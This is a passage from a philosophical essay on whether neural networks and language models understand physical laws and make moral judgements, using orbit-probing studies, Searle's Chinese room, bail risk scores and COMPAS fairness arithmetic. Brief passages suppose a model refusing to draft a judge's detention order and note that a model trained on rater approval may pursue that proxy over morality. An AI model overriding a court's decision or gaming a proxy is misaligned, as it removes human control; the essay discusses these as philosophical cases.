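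Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, blamed the test instead of the network. Further training changes a network, so it may destroy the knowledge researchers are trying to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment and applied a linear probe to the original network without changing it. Across 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits, the probe's estimates of the force had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values. After the further training that Vafa and colleagues used, the correlation was 0.05. All the stars in the further training data had the same mass, which may have led the network to lose what it had learned about speed and distance.

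Further training can also mislead in the opposite direction. Internò and colleagues tested networks that had failed to learn how a supernova develops. The probe estimated the energy with an average error of 140%, but a retrained network had an error of only 18%. Someone who saw only the retrained network might have concluded that it had understood supernovae before the retraining.

A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R² of about 0.83, close to what Liu and colleagues found in their networks with a long context. Ordinary training on orbits seems to give a network some information about forces, but not a precise version of Newton's law. The formula that Internò and colleagues extracted contained the right 1/*r*² term and an extra expression that doesn't belong. Like the classifiers that look for beliefs, probes can pick up information that the network never uses, so they don't show that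 the original network predicted orbits by calculating forces.

The experiments show that a network can predict almost perfectly while representing the underlying law poorly. But Liu and colleagues got one to represent the force almost exactly by changing its input and context, so there is no sign that networks cannot learn such laws.

### Language models and unfamiliar laws

None of this applies straightforwardly to large language models. The orbit networks were trained only on positions, while a language model's training text includes Newton's physics, and the model can state his law, derive Kepler's rule from it and say what a heavier sun would do. By the definition in terms of abilities, the model already has some understanding of orbits, though it might just be repeating what physicists have written. Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on three language models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet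 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's positions at 450 times and the strength of the force at ten of them, without saying that these ten numbers were forces, and asked for the other 440. Most of the predictions were poor. This suggests that the models failed to recognise where Newton's law applied, not that they didn't know it.

Researchers now test language models on physical laws that nobody has written about, so that the models cannot simply repeat what they have read. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) used 22 simulated worlds with features such as invisible particles, extra dimensions, or forces that change over time. A model could place particles in a world, watch them move and try again. It then had to submit a written explanation, which another model marked against an expert's criteria, and a program that predicted new movements. To pass, it needed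 a prediction error under 10% and an explanation score of at least 0.9 out of 1.

Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26% of the worlds on a single attempt and half of them within five. GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions but passed only 36% within five attempts. Its average explanation score was 0.59, compared with 0.61 for Claude, which is too small a difference to mean much. The more informative result is that GPT-5.5's explanations stopped improving after about four rounds of experiments, although its predictions kept getting better. Wiemann and colleagues think it tended to settle on a law early and then adjust the numbers in it, as Ptolemy's followers are often said to have done when they added circles to their model of the heavens. Still, GPT-5.5 did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.4, which passed fewer than 5% of the worlds within five attempts.

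In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared fit and scientific validity directly. They asked fourteen models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, for formulas that fitted the data in 118 problems from current research. When two models' formulas for the same problem fitted unequally well, the better-fitting formula was also more scientifically valid in only 53.6% of comparisons (chance would give 50%), counting ties in validity as half. In a nuclear physics problem, one model's best-fitting formula included a peak that doesn't exist.

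In another part of the study, the researchers added new terms to published laws and let the models run simulated experiments to find the altered versions. A model scored 50 if it found only the published formula and 100 if it found the whole altered law. GPT-6 averaged 72.5, compared with 58.3 for GPT-5.5 and 58.7 for Claude Opus 5.5. Since the altered laws were new, GPT-6 can't have recalled the added terms from memory.

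Telling a model to look for a law already gives it some help. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, put twelve models in a simulated room with balls and boxes, and changed one law of physics without telling the models. In one version of the room, a steady force moved a red ball north, but pushing or throwing any object stopped the force for a while. GPT-6 Astra detected that the red ball had started moving at an odd moment, dropped its planned collision test and found the rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash recorded a similar movement but carried on with its plan.

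To count as a discovery, a report had to state the law correctly and support it with experiments. Astra did this in 16.7% of its runs, and the other eleven models never did. When the researchers told Astra that the laws might be different and gave it a clue, its rate rose to 28.6%. Claude Opus 5 also stated the right law in 16.7% of its runs, but none of its reports had enough experimental support. In Pearl's terms, it had an explanation that fitted its observations but had not done the experiments needed to rule out others.

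Astra did do such an experiment in a room where a red ball and a blue ball changed colour whenever they collided. Either the balls were swapping colours, or any collision turned a red ball blue and a blue ball red. Both explanations predict the same result when a red ball hits a blue one, so Astra collided two red balls. They stayed red, which meant the balls were swapping colours.

People can inspect a language model's world model if the language model writes it as a program. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026), 134 of the 135 programs that models wrote to simulate games were valid and ran, but only 28 had exactly the same structure as the reference version. Most of the errors were additions, and a program with an unnecessary part may still make correct predictions, so the other 106 valid programs were not necessarily useless. But with so few exact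 matches, checking that a program runs gives little evidence of whether the model has the right idea of the game.

The best language models of late 2026 can therefore sometimes find an unfamiliar law, explain it and design an experiment to test it. By the definition based on abilities, they have some understanding of the worlds in which they succeed. But they do this unreliably, and how accurately they predict is a poor indicator of whether they have succeeded.

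### Searle's Chinese room

John Searle thought that no ability of this kind could establish understanding. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. He doesn't know any Chinese. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and he follows the rules for matching shapes with other shapes and passes characters back. The rules are so good that his answers are indistinguishable from those of a native speaker. His argument can be set out like this:

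1. Suppose that running a certain program is enough for understanding Chinese.
2. Then anybody who runs that program understands Chinese.
3. Searle could run the program by following its rules by hand.
4. He still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese.
5. So running a program is never enough for understanding Chinese.

Searle argued that a program works only on the shapes of symbols, and that shapes alone don't give symbols meaning. He accepted that some machines can think, since he considered the brain a machine, but he thought understanding depends on biological powers like the brain's. A computer without those powers would only simulate understanding, however well it answered.

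The systems reply rejects the second premise. Searle is only one part of the room, like a single processor in a computer, and the whole system, including the rule book and the boxes, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

This answer isn't decisive. If Searle had memorised the rules, he could ask himself in English whether he understood Chinese and answer no, while the program running in his head answered yes in Chinese. Searle would say that the Chinese answer is just more shapes, but a defender of the systems reply can say that his brain is running two systems and only one of them speaks English. Searle found it absurd that a man and some bits of paper could together understand something that the man didn't. It does sound absurd, but our intuitions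 may be unreliable for a system this large. A language model with 100 billion adjustable numbers needs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions to produce one token, which would take Searle more than six thousand years at one a second.

Supporters of the robot reply accept that a program shut in a room might not understand anything, but claim that it would if it controlled a robot with cameras and arms. The Chinese word for "hamburger" would then be connected to hamburgers and not only to other words. Searle pointed out that they were conceding that shuffling symbols is not enough for understanding. He also imagined himself inside the robot, receiving the camera's signals as more symbols and sending out others that moved the arms, without knowing what any of them were for. But this shows only that he wouldn't understand. If understanding belongs to the whole robot, the person doing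 the calculations inside doesn't need to know what the symbols refer to, just as no single nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain knows what a hamburger is. Searle's answer relies on the same assumption as the rest of his argument, that the system understands only if he does.

Experiments on prediction can't refute Searle's Chinese room argument, because he stipulated that the room answers perfectly. Even if it explained tides in Chinese, discovered a new law of physics and passed every inductive bias probe, Searle, inside the room, would still only be matching shapes. Finding an accurate world model in the rules wouldn't change his mind either, since he could follow those rules without understanding Chinese.

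The experiments matter more to Searle's opponents than to Searle. The rule book might be an enormous list of ready-made answers, one for each possible conversation, and few people would think a system using such a list understands Chinese. It might instead contain a representation of the things the questions are about, which the rules update and use to work out answers. The systems reply is much more plausible for this second kind of rule book. Experiments such as Li's, in which changing a network's internal representation of the board changed its moves, help to show which kind a network resembles.

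Searle was asking whether symbols mean anything to the system that uses them. Understanding in that sense is different from the understanding that separates Newton from Kepler. A fluent speaker of Chinese may have no idea why there are tides, and the room could explain tides in Chinese even if Searle is right that nobody in it understands the explanation. People can test much of what they need to know about a system's grasp of its subject without settling his question. If a language model recommends keeping the nineteen-year-old in jail because he missed a hearing, the judge can change the file to say that the court excused his absence and see whether the recommendation changes.

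## Why a prediction does not settle a decision

Suppose exactly 30% of defendants with the nineteen-year-old's score commit an offence before trial. The judge still can't tell from this figure whether to release him. David Hume gave the general reason in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740). He noticed that writers on morality moved from claims about what is so to claims about what ought to be so without explaining the step. On the usual reading, his point was that no statement of what ought to be follows from statements of fact alone, a principle some philosophers call Hume's Law.

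Interpreters disagree about whether Hume meant anything so general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* explains that some think he meant only that people couldn't have discovered right and wrong by reasoning, without feelings of approval and disapproval. They point out that he himself often drew moral conclusions from facts about how people's characters affect others' feelings. This dispute doesn't affect the bail case, because a risk score contains no information about what anyone approves of.

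An argument for detaining the defendant might go like this:

1. He has a 30% chance of committing an offence before trial.
2. The court ought to detain anyone whose chance is above 25%.
3. So the court ought to detain him.

People who say "he's high risk, so keep him in" leave out the second step. In a county that uses the PSA, officials have usually written something like that step into their matrix. But the judge still needs a reason to follow the matrix, because the fact that it recommends detention doesn't establish that she ought to detain him. Better data might change the 30% to 28%, but no amount of data about defendants would show that the cut-off should be 25%.

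### Where to set the threshold

One way to choose a cut-off is to assume that the court should do whatever has the lower expected cost. This is already a moral assumption, but many people would accept it. Let *p* be the probability that the defendant will offend if released, *H* the harm of releasing someone who offends, and *W* the wrong of detaining someone who would not have offended. Releasing him has an expected cost of *pH*, and detaining him has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*W*. Detention costs less when

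*pH* > (1 − *p*)*W*

Adding *pW* to both sides gives *p*(*W* + *H*) > *W*, so the court should detain him when

*p* > *W*/(*W* + *H*)

If a wrongful detention is four times as bad as a missed offence, the threshold for detention is a risk of 80%. If they are equally bad, it is 50%, and if a wrongful detention is only a quarter as bad, it is 20%. A judge with either of the first two views should release a man with a 30% risk, and a judge with the third should detain him, though all three accept the same prediction.

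Published estimates of the weights differ widely. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates that missing an offender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm. If those estimates held for bail, the threshold would be between 28% and about 6%, or lower. Stevenson and Mayson got a very different result in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, where they asked people to compare being jailed with being the victim of a crime. The median respondent thought a day in jail was as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. People who had been in jail or had been victims of crime gave similar answers.

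Stevenson and Mayson also object to counting only the detentions of people who would not have offended. American law forbids punishing people before trial, so they argue that a court must give full weight to the suffering of everyone it detains, including those who would have offended. If detention does harm *D* to each person detained, the court should detain a defendant only when *pH* > *D*, or *p* > *D*/*H*. If a month in jail is as bad as an aggravated assault, as the median respondent thought, the earlier formula, with *W* equal to *H*, allows a month's detention to prevent an assault once the risk passes 50%. Under Stevenson and Mayson's formula, that detention would do as much harm as it prevented even if the assault were certain.

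Actual risks are far lower than either figure. In one study of COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, defendants in the highest-risk group had a 2.5% chance of arrest for a violent offence within a month. A court would have to jail forty of them for a month to prevent one such offence on average. By Stevenson and Mayson's reasoning, that would be worthwhile only if the offence were more than forty times as bad as a month in jail, which somebody might believe of a murder but hardly of a punch.

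However, the survey is only evidence of which harm people would rather suffer. To supply the missing premise, a court that uses the median answer also needs a reason to think that the state should treat defendants according to that answer.

### Whether detention is a cost to be traded

Some people reject the whole calculation. They think the state should not lock up anyone to prevent a crime, because a responsible adult has a right not to be jailed for something he hasn't done. Stevenson and Mayson acknowledge that many thoughtful people hold this view.

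The rights view does not fit the formula, even if *W* is enormous. That would push the threshold towards 1, but a threshold that high would still allow detention if a prediction were nearly certain, and someone who holds the view would object even then. The formula also treats detention as wrong only when the defendant would not have offended, whereas on the rights view it wrongs even a defendant who would have, because at the time he has done nothing to forfeit his liberty.

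The law doesn't accept this view. American courts allow detention before trial when the government's interest in safety "outweighs" the defendant's interest in liberty, and governments also quarantine people who have done nothing wrong. A defender of the right can reply that quarantine is different, because an infected person can't choose not to be contagious, while a defendant can choose not to offend. This is a good reply, but the defender still has to say what should be done about a man who has credibly promised to kill a witness. The dispute is about what the state owes a defendant, and a better risk score wouldn't help resolve it.

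### The dispute over COMPAS

A county also has to decide how to distribute its mistakes. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported on COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida, and concluded that the tool was biased. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high risk. Among those who did reoffend, Black defendants were about half as likely to have been rated low risk. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same thing for both groups, because roughly equal shares of the Black and white defendants who received one went on to reoffend.

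Both sides had their figures right. To see how, imagine a tool that flags people as high risk in two groups of 1,000. In group A, 500 people will offend, and in group B, 200 will. In both groups, the tool flags 70% of the future offenders, and 70% of the people it flags do offend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Future offenders | 500 | 200 |
| Future offenders flagged | 350 | 140 |
| Everyone flagged | 500 | 200 |
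| Non-offenders wrongly flagged | 150 | 60 |
| All non-offenders | 500 | 800 |
| Share of non-offenders wrongly flagged | 30% | 7.5% |

A person in group A who would never have offended is four times as likely to be flagged as a similar person in group B. Nobody has to have treated the groups differently for this to happen. Chouldechova gives the general relationship. If *b* is the share of a group who will offend, *v* the share of flagged people who offend, and *t* the share of offenders whom the tool flags, then the share of non-offenders wrongly flagged is

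*b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *t*

For group A this is 1 × 3/7 × 0.7, or 0.3, and for group B it is 1/4 × 3/7 × 0.7, or 0.075. When *v* and *t* are the same in both groups but *b* is not, the results have to differ. In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants reoffended, compared with 39% of white defendants. A rating that meant the same for both groups was therefore bound to produce unequal errors of one kind or the other. (Some of the difference between 51% and 39% may reflect whom the police arrest, but the arithmetic is the same whatever the cause.)

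Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about probability scores. They set out three conditions that a fair score might have to meet:

- Among people with a score of 30%, about 30% should offend, and this should be true within each group.
- People who will offend should have the same average score in each group.
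- People who won't offend should have the same average score in each group.

A method can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups offend at the same rate, and it can come close only if one of those is nearly true. ProPublica complained that COMPAS violated the last two conditions, and ProPublica's critics answered that it met the first. The theorem applies to any way of assigning probabilities to people, so replacing the tool with a judge's own estimates wouldn't avoid the conflict.

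The county could equalise the rates of wrongful flags by flagging more people in group B. To reach 30% there, it would have to flag 240 people who won't offend. Even if it also flagged all 200 people who will, fewer than half of the 440 people flagged in group B would offend, compared with 70% in group A. A judge who knew this would have reason to take the flag less seriously for people in group B, which would undo the change.

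The harm an error does depends on how the county uses the flag. If each flag leads to thirty days in jail, people in group A who wouldn't have offended spend an average of nine days there, and those in group B spend two and a quarter. If it leads to an extra text message about the court date, hardly anyone will mind being flagged by mistake. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. The theorems support her, since they show that a county can't meet every demand people have made in the name of fairness but don't establish which ones it should give up. Applying one threshold to everybody, in line with the cost formula, is also a choice, because it usually means accepting that innocent people in one group go to jail more often than innocent people in the other.

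### Cheap prediction and the value of judgement

Economists make a similar distinction for practical reasons. In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) argue that recent progress in AI amounts to a fall in the cost of prediction. They use "judgement" more narrowly than usual, to mean working out how good or bad each action would be in each situation. A bank that thinks a card payment may be fraudulent has to know how bad it would be to approve a fraud and how bad it would be to turn away an honest customer. A scan might show that a liver mass has a 33.3% chance of being malignant, but whether to operate depends on how much worse it is to leave a cancer alone than to operate on someone who doesn't have it, so the doctor, like the bank, needs something like *W* and *H*.

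Better prediction makes only some kinds of judgement more valuable. In the model in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018), someone without a prediction chooses the safe option unless she notices a hidden benefit in the riskier one. For example, a cautious judge without a risk score might detain a man unless she learned that he looks after his disabled mother. If a reliable score indicates that he won't offend, she will release him anyway, so learning about his mother makes no difference. But a hidden cost could now change her decision, such as a victim who lives next door and would be terrified to see him even if he did nothing. Better prediction therefore makes it less useful to notice hidden benefits and more useful to notice hidden costs.

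*The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) adds a different skill, opportunity judgement, which is the ability to spot something worth improving. Somebody in the county might notice, for instance, that defendants miss morning hearings because the first bus arrives at ten. The paper also points out that an organisation has to specify its judgement in advance to automate a decision fully. County officials do this when they draw up a matrix, which is why the matrix has no entry for the mother or the neighbour.

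The bank's decision is simpler than the court's in one respect, because the bank bears most of the losses from its own mistakes and can weigh them by its own interests. A judge's mistakes harm defendants and victims, so how much she dislikes each outcome doesn't show how much it should count.

### Learning the weights from people's choices

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb wrote in 2019 that working out payoffs "is not a prediction problem". The best reply is in the conclusion of their own 2018 paper. Each time a person overrules a machine because she has seen a hidden cost, she gives it data. With enough of this data, the machine may be able to predict when she would object, in which case prediction replaces her judgement.

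The threshold formula shows how this might work in court. If a judge releases defendants below a 30% risk and detains those above it, a system can use the formula to infer how she weighs the two errors. A threshold of 0.3 means that *W*/*H* is 0.3/0.7, so she apparently treats a wrongful detention as a bit less than half as bad as a missed offence. From thousands of decisions, the system could also learn how she responds to disabled mothers and frightened neighbours. Agrawal and colleagues point out that some situations are too rare to learn from, some information is private, and workers may sabotage the training of a machine that will replace them. Language models partly avoid these obstacles by learning from what people have written about situations they never faced. Researchers have tested how well these models' moral verdicts match people's.

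More seriously, choices reflect mistakes as well as values. Suppose the judge detains people whose actual risk is above 30%, but she overestimates danger, and a 30% risk looks to her like 60%. Her real threshold is then 60%, which means she thinks a wrongful detention is one and a half times as bad as a missed offence. Yet she makes exactly the same decisions as a well-informed judge who thinks a wrongful detention is less than half as bad as a missed offence.

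Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem is general. They described a person as a set of values and a planner, which turns those values into actions and includes all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any set of values, some planner would produce that behaviour from those values. A system could therefore know everything the judge would ever do and still be unable to rule out that she wants the opposite of what she seems to want and is very bad at getting it.

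Scientists usually deal with this sort of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation. One of the simplest explanations is that the judge values doing exactly what she does, and so never makes a mistake. The explanation with her values reversed is about as simple as the sensible one. This part of their argument is less rigorous, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and they have to assume a reasonable one.

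People still work out what others value, and often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they could not have learned from behaviour alone, and that builders would have to give a system some of these assumptions. A builder might assume, for example, that judges mean what they say when they explain a decision. The theorem therefore rules out learning values from behaviour without any assumptions about how people go wrong, but it doesn't prove that machines can't learn values.

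Armstrong and Mindermann call their result an instance of Hume's problem, but it seems to concern an earlier step, which is discovering what the judge values. That is a question of fact, though a hard one. Suppose a system has answered it and can predict how she or the public would weigh any two harms. A county might sensibly prefer those predictions to weights that a committee chose hastily, but someone would still have to argue that people are right to value what they do. If the county's judges have for years cared less about wrongly jailing poor defendants than rich ones, a system that accurately predicts their weights will reproduce the same difference, and improving its accuracy won't correct it.

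One could try to avoid this problem by predicting what people would value if they were better informed and had thought for longer. That might well remove some prejudices, but it still needs the premise that courts ought to follow the views people would hold then. Or one could argue that in a democracy courts should use whatever weights the public accepts. Both premises are defensible, but neither follows from the data.

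This problem applies to people as well as machines, because the fact that the judge has her own weights doesn't show that they are correct. If a defendant's lawyer asks why a missed offence should count for more than twice as much as a wrongful detention, an appeal to the judge's past decisions is no better an answer from her than from a system trained on them.

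## What a moral judgement requires

Suppose a court gives a language model the nineteen-year-old's file, and the model writes that it would be wrong to keep him in jail over a hearing he missed because he was in hospital. If the judge wrote that, nobody would doubt that she had made a moral judgement. Philosophers who doubt that the model has made one suggest several things it might lack. A moral judgement may have to be about right and wrong themselves, respond to the reasons that make the verdict correct, and move whoever makes it to act. Perhaps whoever makes it must be able to feel, or must have suffered harm, or must be someone others can blame. These suggestions need testing on people as well as machines, because a requirement that human judges often fail to meet can't be what separates them from the model.

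### Judgements about right and wrong

In *Machines and Moral Judgment*, Sparks distinguishes judgements with moral content from judgements that merely matter morally. A PSA score can matter a great deal to the defendant, but it is only about missed hearings and arrests. A moral judgement is about what is right or good, and for Sparks these words can't be shorthand for anything else. Someone who thinks "right" means "makes people happiest" hasn't grasped its meaning, even if making people happiest always is right. To grasp it, she has to be able to wonder whether making people happiest would be right in a particular case.

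The PSA fails this test. So does a chess program, for which a good move is just one that makes winning more likely. A language model does better, since it can explain why following the county's matrix might be wrong or why a popular decision might be unjust. But it may not be using "wrong" in the full moral sense. R. M. Hare pointed out in *The Language of Morals* (1952) that people sometimes use moral words as if in inverted commas, to report what others approve of. Developers trained the model on what people had written and on what raters liked, so its verdict on the defendant might be only a prediction that people would call his detention wrong.

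If the model sometimes argues that most people are mistaken, that is slight evidence against this suspicion, but people have written such arguments too. Children also start by picking up other people's moral words. A toddler who says that hitting is wrong may mean only that it makes adults angry, and she comes to mean more gradually.

### Beliefs or attitudes

Imagine a judge who agrees that jailing the man would be wrong, can explain why, and doesn't care. She signs the order because it is nearly lunchtime. Philosophers disagree about whether she has really judged that it would be wrong, because these three claims are all plausible but can't all be true:

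1. Moral judgements are beliefs.
2. Anyone who makes a moral judgement is at least slightly inclined to act on it.
3. Beliefs can't move anyone to act without a separate desire.

Sparks explains the third claim, which philosophers call the Humean theory of motivation, in terms of direction of fit. People try to make their beliefs fit the world and the world fit their desires. Moral judgements seem to have both directions of fit, since people want them to be true and also want to do what they judge to be right.

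Those who give up the first claim think a moral judgement is an attitude, such as disapproval. On this view, the uncaring judge is using "wrong" in what Hare called the "inverted-commas" sense. The model hasn't made a moral judgement either, unless it disapproves of something. If disapproving just means tending to avoid and discourage, an agent that argues against the detention and refuses to draft the order might disapprove of it. If disapproving means feeling something like indignation, only a conscious model could disapprove.

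Those who give up the second claim think the judge has made a genuine moral judgement but is a bad judge. If they are right, the model needs only a belief with moral content to make a moral judgement. It may not have beliefs, but a lack of feeling would be an obstacle only if belief required feeling.

One can also reject the third claim and hold that seeing something as wrong can move a person by itself. Someone who thinks this can accept that moral judgements are beliefs, but will still suspect that the uncaring judge hasn't fully seen what is wrong with jailing the man.

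Depression makes the second claim hard to defend without changes. A severely depressed woman may believe that she ought to visit her dying father and yet feel no inclination to go. It seems wrong to deny that she really believes this. Defenders of the claim usually reply that moral judgements move people only when they are thinking rationally. Suppose a model calls the detention wrong and then drafts the order as soon as a clerk asks. It might resemble the depressed woman, the uncaring judge or a parrot, and we can't tell which from this behaviour alone.

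### Rules and reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, were writing about weapons that choose their own targets, but much of what they argued applies to other decisions. One of their objections is that machines will get moral questions wrong:

1. A machine can apply morality only by following rules that programmers have written.
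2. No set of rules tells someone who lacks moral judgement what to do in every situation.
3. So a machine will make moral mistakes that a person of good judgement would avoid.

The second premise is that morality can't be codified. It resembles Kant's point about the regress of rules, but is about morality in particular. Purves and colleagues note that even philosophers who defend general moral theories accept something like it. John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, thought that nobody could frame rules of conduct that needed no exceptions. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) gives the example of a programmer who wants a system to avoid making people suffer, so she tells it not to make them cry. The programmer then has to add an exception for vaccinating children, and sooner or later the system will meet a case she hasn't thought of.

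Learned systems are a counterexample to the first premise, since nobody gave language models a rule about crying. But a network that always decided well wouldn't refute the second premise, even though a person with no moral sense could in principle do its arithmetic by hand, as Searle might in his room, and reach the right verdict. The steps of that arithmetic wouldn't be the rules that Mill and others had in mind, because none of them would mention suffering or a broken promise.

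Véliz's example also illustrates her worry that a system will pursue a proxy for morality instead of morality itself. Learning doesn't remove this problem, because the approval of raters is a proxy too, and a network trained to get it may go wrong in cases unlike any that the raters saw. We would need experiments to find out how often this happens.

Purves and colleagues' other objection would apply even to a machine that made no mistakes:

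1. Whoever decides to kill someone ought to do so for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason requires certain attitudes, such as a belief that the reason counts in favour of the act.
3. Machines have no such attitudes.
4. So there is a moral objection to letting machines decide whom to kill, even if they would kill only the people a good soldier would.

Purves and colleagues compare an autonomous weapon to a sociopathic soldier who kills only legitimate targets but to whom human life means nothing. Most people would be uneasy about sending him to war, and more uneasy about sending an army of soldiers like him. Purves and colleagues don't think this objection justifies an absolute ban, because it could be outweighed if, for example, the machines were much less likely than soldiers to kill civilians by mistake. They also accept that the objection applies to a landmine that can tell soldiers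 from civilians but not to an ordinary landmine, since only the more sophisticated one would choose its victims.

The soldier is a less convincing comparison than he first seems, because a reliable sociopath is hard to imagine. If we suspect that he would shoot civilians when nobody was watching, we are uneasy about the risk, which the example is supposed to exclude. Purves and colleagues also discuss a racist soldier who obeys the laws of war but enjoys killing people he hates. His motive does seem to wrong his victims, but he acts for a bad reason, whereas on their account the machine acts for no reason.

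A functionalist would deny the third premise, at least for some machines. Functionalists think that to have an attitude is to be in a state that plays a certain role. On this view, a model believes that the hospital stay counts against detention if it reasons that way across many variations of the case, and stops when it learns that the defendant made up the stay.

Even if the objection succeeds, it is about acting, not judging. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to turn in Jim, who is escaping from slavery, but can't bring himself to do it. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues that Huck deserves credit because he protects Jim out of a recognition that Jim is a person like himself. If she is right, Huck acts for the right reason while making the wrong moral judgement. Conversely, a judge may correctly conclude that jailing a defendant would be wrong, but release him only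 because she fears being overturned on appeal.

### Feeling and the experience of harm

In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves like one but has no experiences. Véliz asks whether a zombie that gave to charity and protected the weak would be a moral agent. She argues that it wouldn't, and that algorithms aren't either, for the same reason:

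1. A moral agent must be morally responsible for what it does, which requires it to be able to act for moral reasons.
2. To act for moral reasons, it has to understand what it means to harm someone, and care about it.
3. Only a being that can feel pleasure and pain can do that.
4. Algorithms feel nothing.
5. So algorithms are not moral agents.

Véliz argues that when a robot offers to carry a stranger's heavy shopping, it is only following an instruction. It doesn't know what aching arms feel like and has no desire to relieve them, so the stranger's aching arms are not its reason for offering.

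Véliz also wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, and that an algorithm that finds poor people for a worthless college to recruit can't decide to quit. This was a fair description of most systems in 2021. A language model today will often change its recommendation when somebody gives it a good argument, and it may refuse to help the college on the grounds that the students would suffer. Véliz could reply that arguments are just more input to a system if nothing matters to it. But her case would then depend on her claims about feeling, not on whether a system can be persuaded.

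Véliz cites psychopaths as evidence that intelligence isn't enough. Many of them are clever and can report what other people think is wrong, but they feel no guilt or sympathy. Research on whether they can tell right from wrong themselves is mixed. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair asked ten psychopaths in British secure hospitals whether various acts would still be wrong if no rule forbade them. Even small children usually say that hitting someone would still be wrong but talking in class wouldn't. The psychopaths didn't make this distinction and tended to say that everything would still be wrong, perhaps because they wanted to seem reformed. Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl (2012) removed that incentive by telling 109 prisoners how many acts on a list were wrong regardless of the rules. The prisoners' overall psychopathy scores made no clear difference to how well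 they identified those acts.

Purves and colleagues acknowledge that, on the evidence, psychopaths may be unable to appreciate moral reasons, or they may recognise moral facts without being moved by them. If they do recognise moral facts, they are like the judge who wants her lunch, and whether they make moral judgements depends on whether such judgements are beliefs or attitudes.

Psychopaths feel pleasure and pain, so they can't show that feeling is necessary for moral understanding. Véliz says only that sentience is necessary, not that it is sufficient, and points to research in which more callous people tended to be less sensitive to pain. People born unable to feel physical pain are a better test. Nicolas Danziger and colleagues studied twelve of them in *Is Pain the Price of Empathy?* (2006). These patients judged pain from other people's faces about as well as anyone else, but tended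 to underestimate how much an injury would hurt when they couldn't see or hear a reaction.

This suggests that people who haven't experienced a harm are worse at estimating it but still have some idea of it. But these patients had presumably felt grief and fear, and Véliz doesn't require experience of every kind of suffering. She points out that someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. Her claim is about beings that have never felt anything, so no human case can test it.

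A language model knows about harm only from descriptions, so it doesn't know what the first night in a cell is like, and neither do most judges. But it may know as well as the judge that this man could lose his job and his flat if he spends three weeks in jail, and many moral judgements require little more than knowing such consequences.

A functionalist about morality denies Véliz's third premise. On this view, a system that responds appropriately to moral reasons, avoids harm and changes its behaviour after criticism is a moral agent, whether or not it feels anything. Véliz doubts that algorithms will ever fully match people in these respects, partly because she thinks morality can't be codified, though that argument is weaker against machine-learning systems. Her more important worry is that if we call algorithms moral agents, we will stop holding the people who build and use them responsible.

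That is a good reason not to shift blame from the county to the model, but it isn't evidence that the functionalist is wrong about the model. Employers can be responsible for what their employees do, even though employees are moral agents. Véliz can reply that the concept of moral agency exists to help us work out whom to hold accountable, so the consequences of applying it matter. Her conclusion is then partly a decision about how to use the concept, and it leaves open whether a system that nobody can sensibly punish might still judge that something is wrong.

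Véliz's fourth premise is plausible but unproven. She admits that she can't prove that algorithms feel nothing, any more than she can prove it of rocks, and puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that algorithms can feel.

### Body and community

Andrej Zwitter, a philosopher and lawyer at the University of Klagenfurt, thinks morality depends on much more than feeling. Wiener's *Gewissen lässt sich nicht installieren* summarises his 2026 paper *The embodied ethics alignment problem of AI*, whose main argument is roughly this:

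1. Ethics grows out of human existence, which includes having a body, being vulnerable, having emotions, living among others and developing a character.
2. AI systems have no body and no place in a community.
3. So they can't be ethical in the strong sense, which means having genuine moral agency.

Zwitter accepts that developers can train such systems to produce ethically acceptable results, and calls this being ethical in the weak sense. Wiener compares this to a child saying sorry because his mother is standing next to him. 5min.at's *Kärntner Experte warnt* also quotes Zwitter as saying that conflicts between values such as freedom and safety often have no single correct solution that mathematics could find. That may well be true, but then a human judge can't find one either, so the difficulty isn't specific to machines.

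The argument needs another premise, because something can grow out of a way of life and later exist without it. Arithmetic probably grew out of counting animals and debts, but a child who has neither can learn it. Zwitter's list suggests a possible premise. A vulnerable being has something to lose, and perhaps nobody can take another's loss seriously without knowing what it is to have something at stake. With that premise, his argument would depend on much the same claim as Véliz's third.

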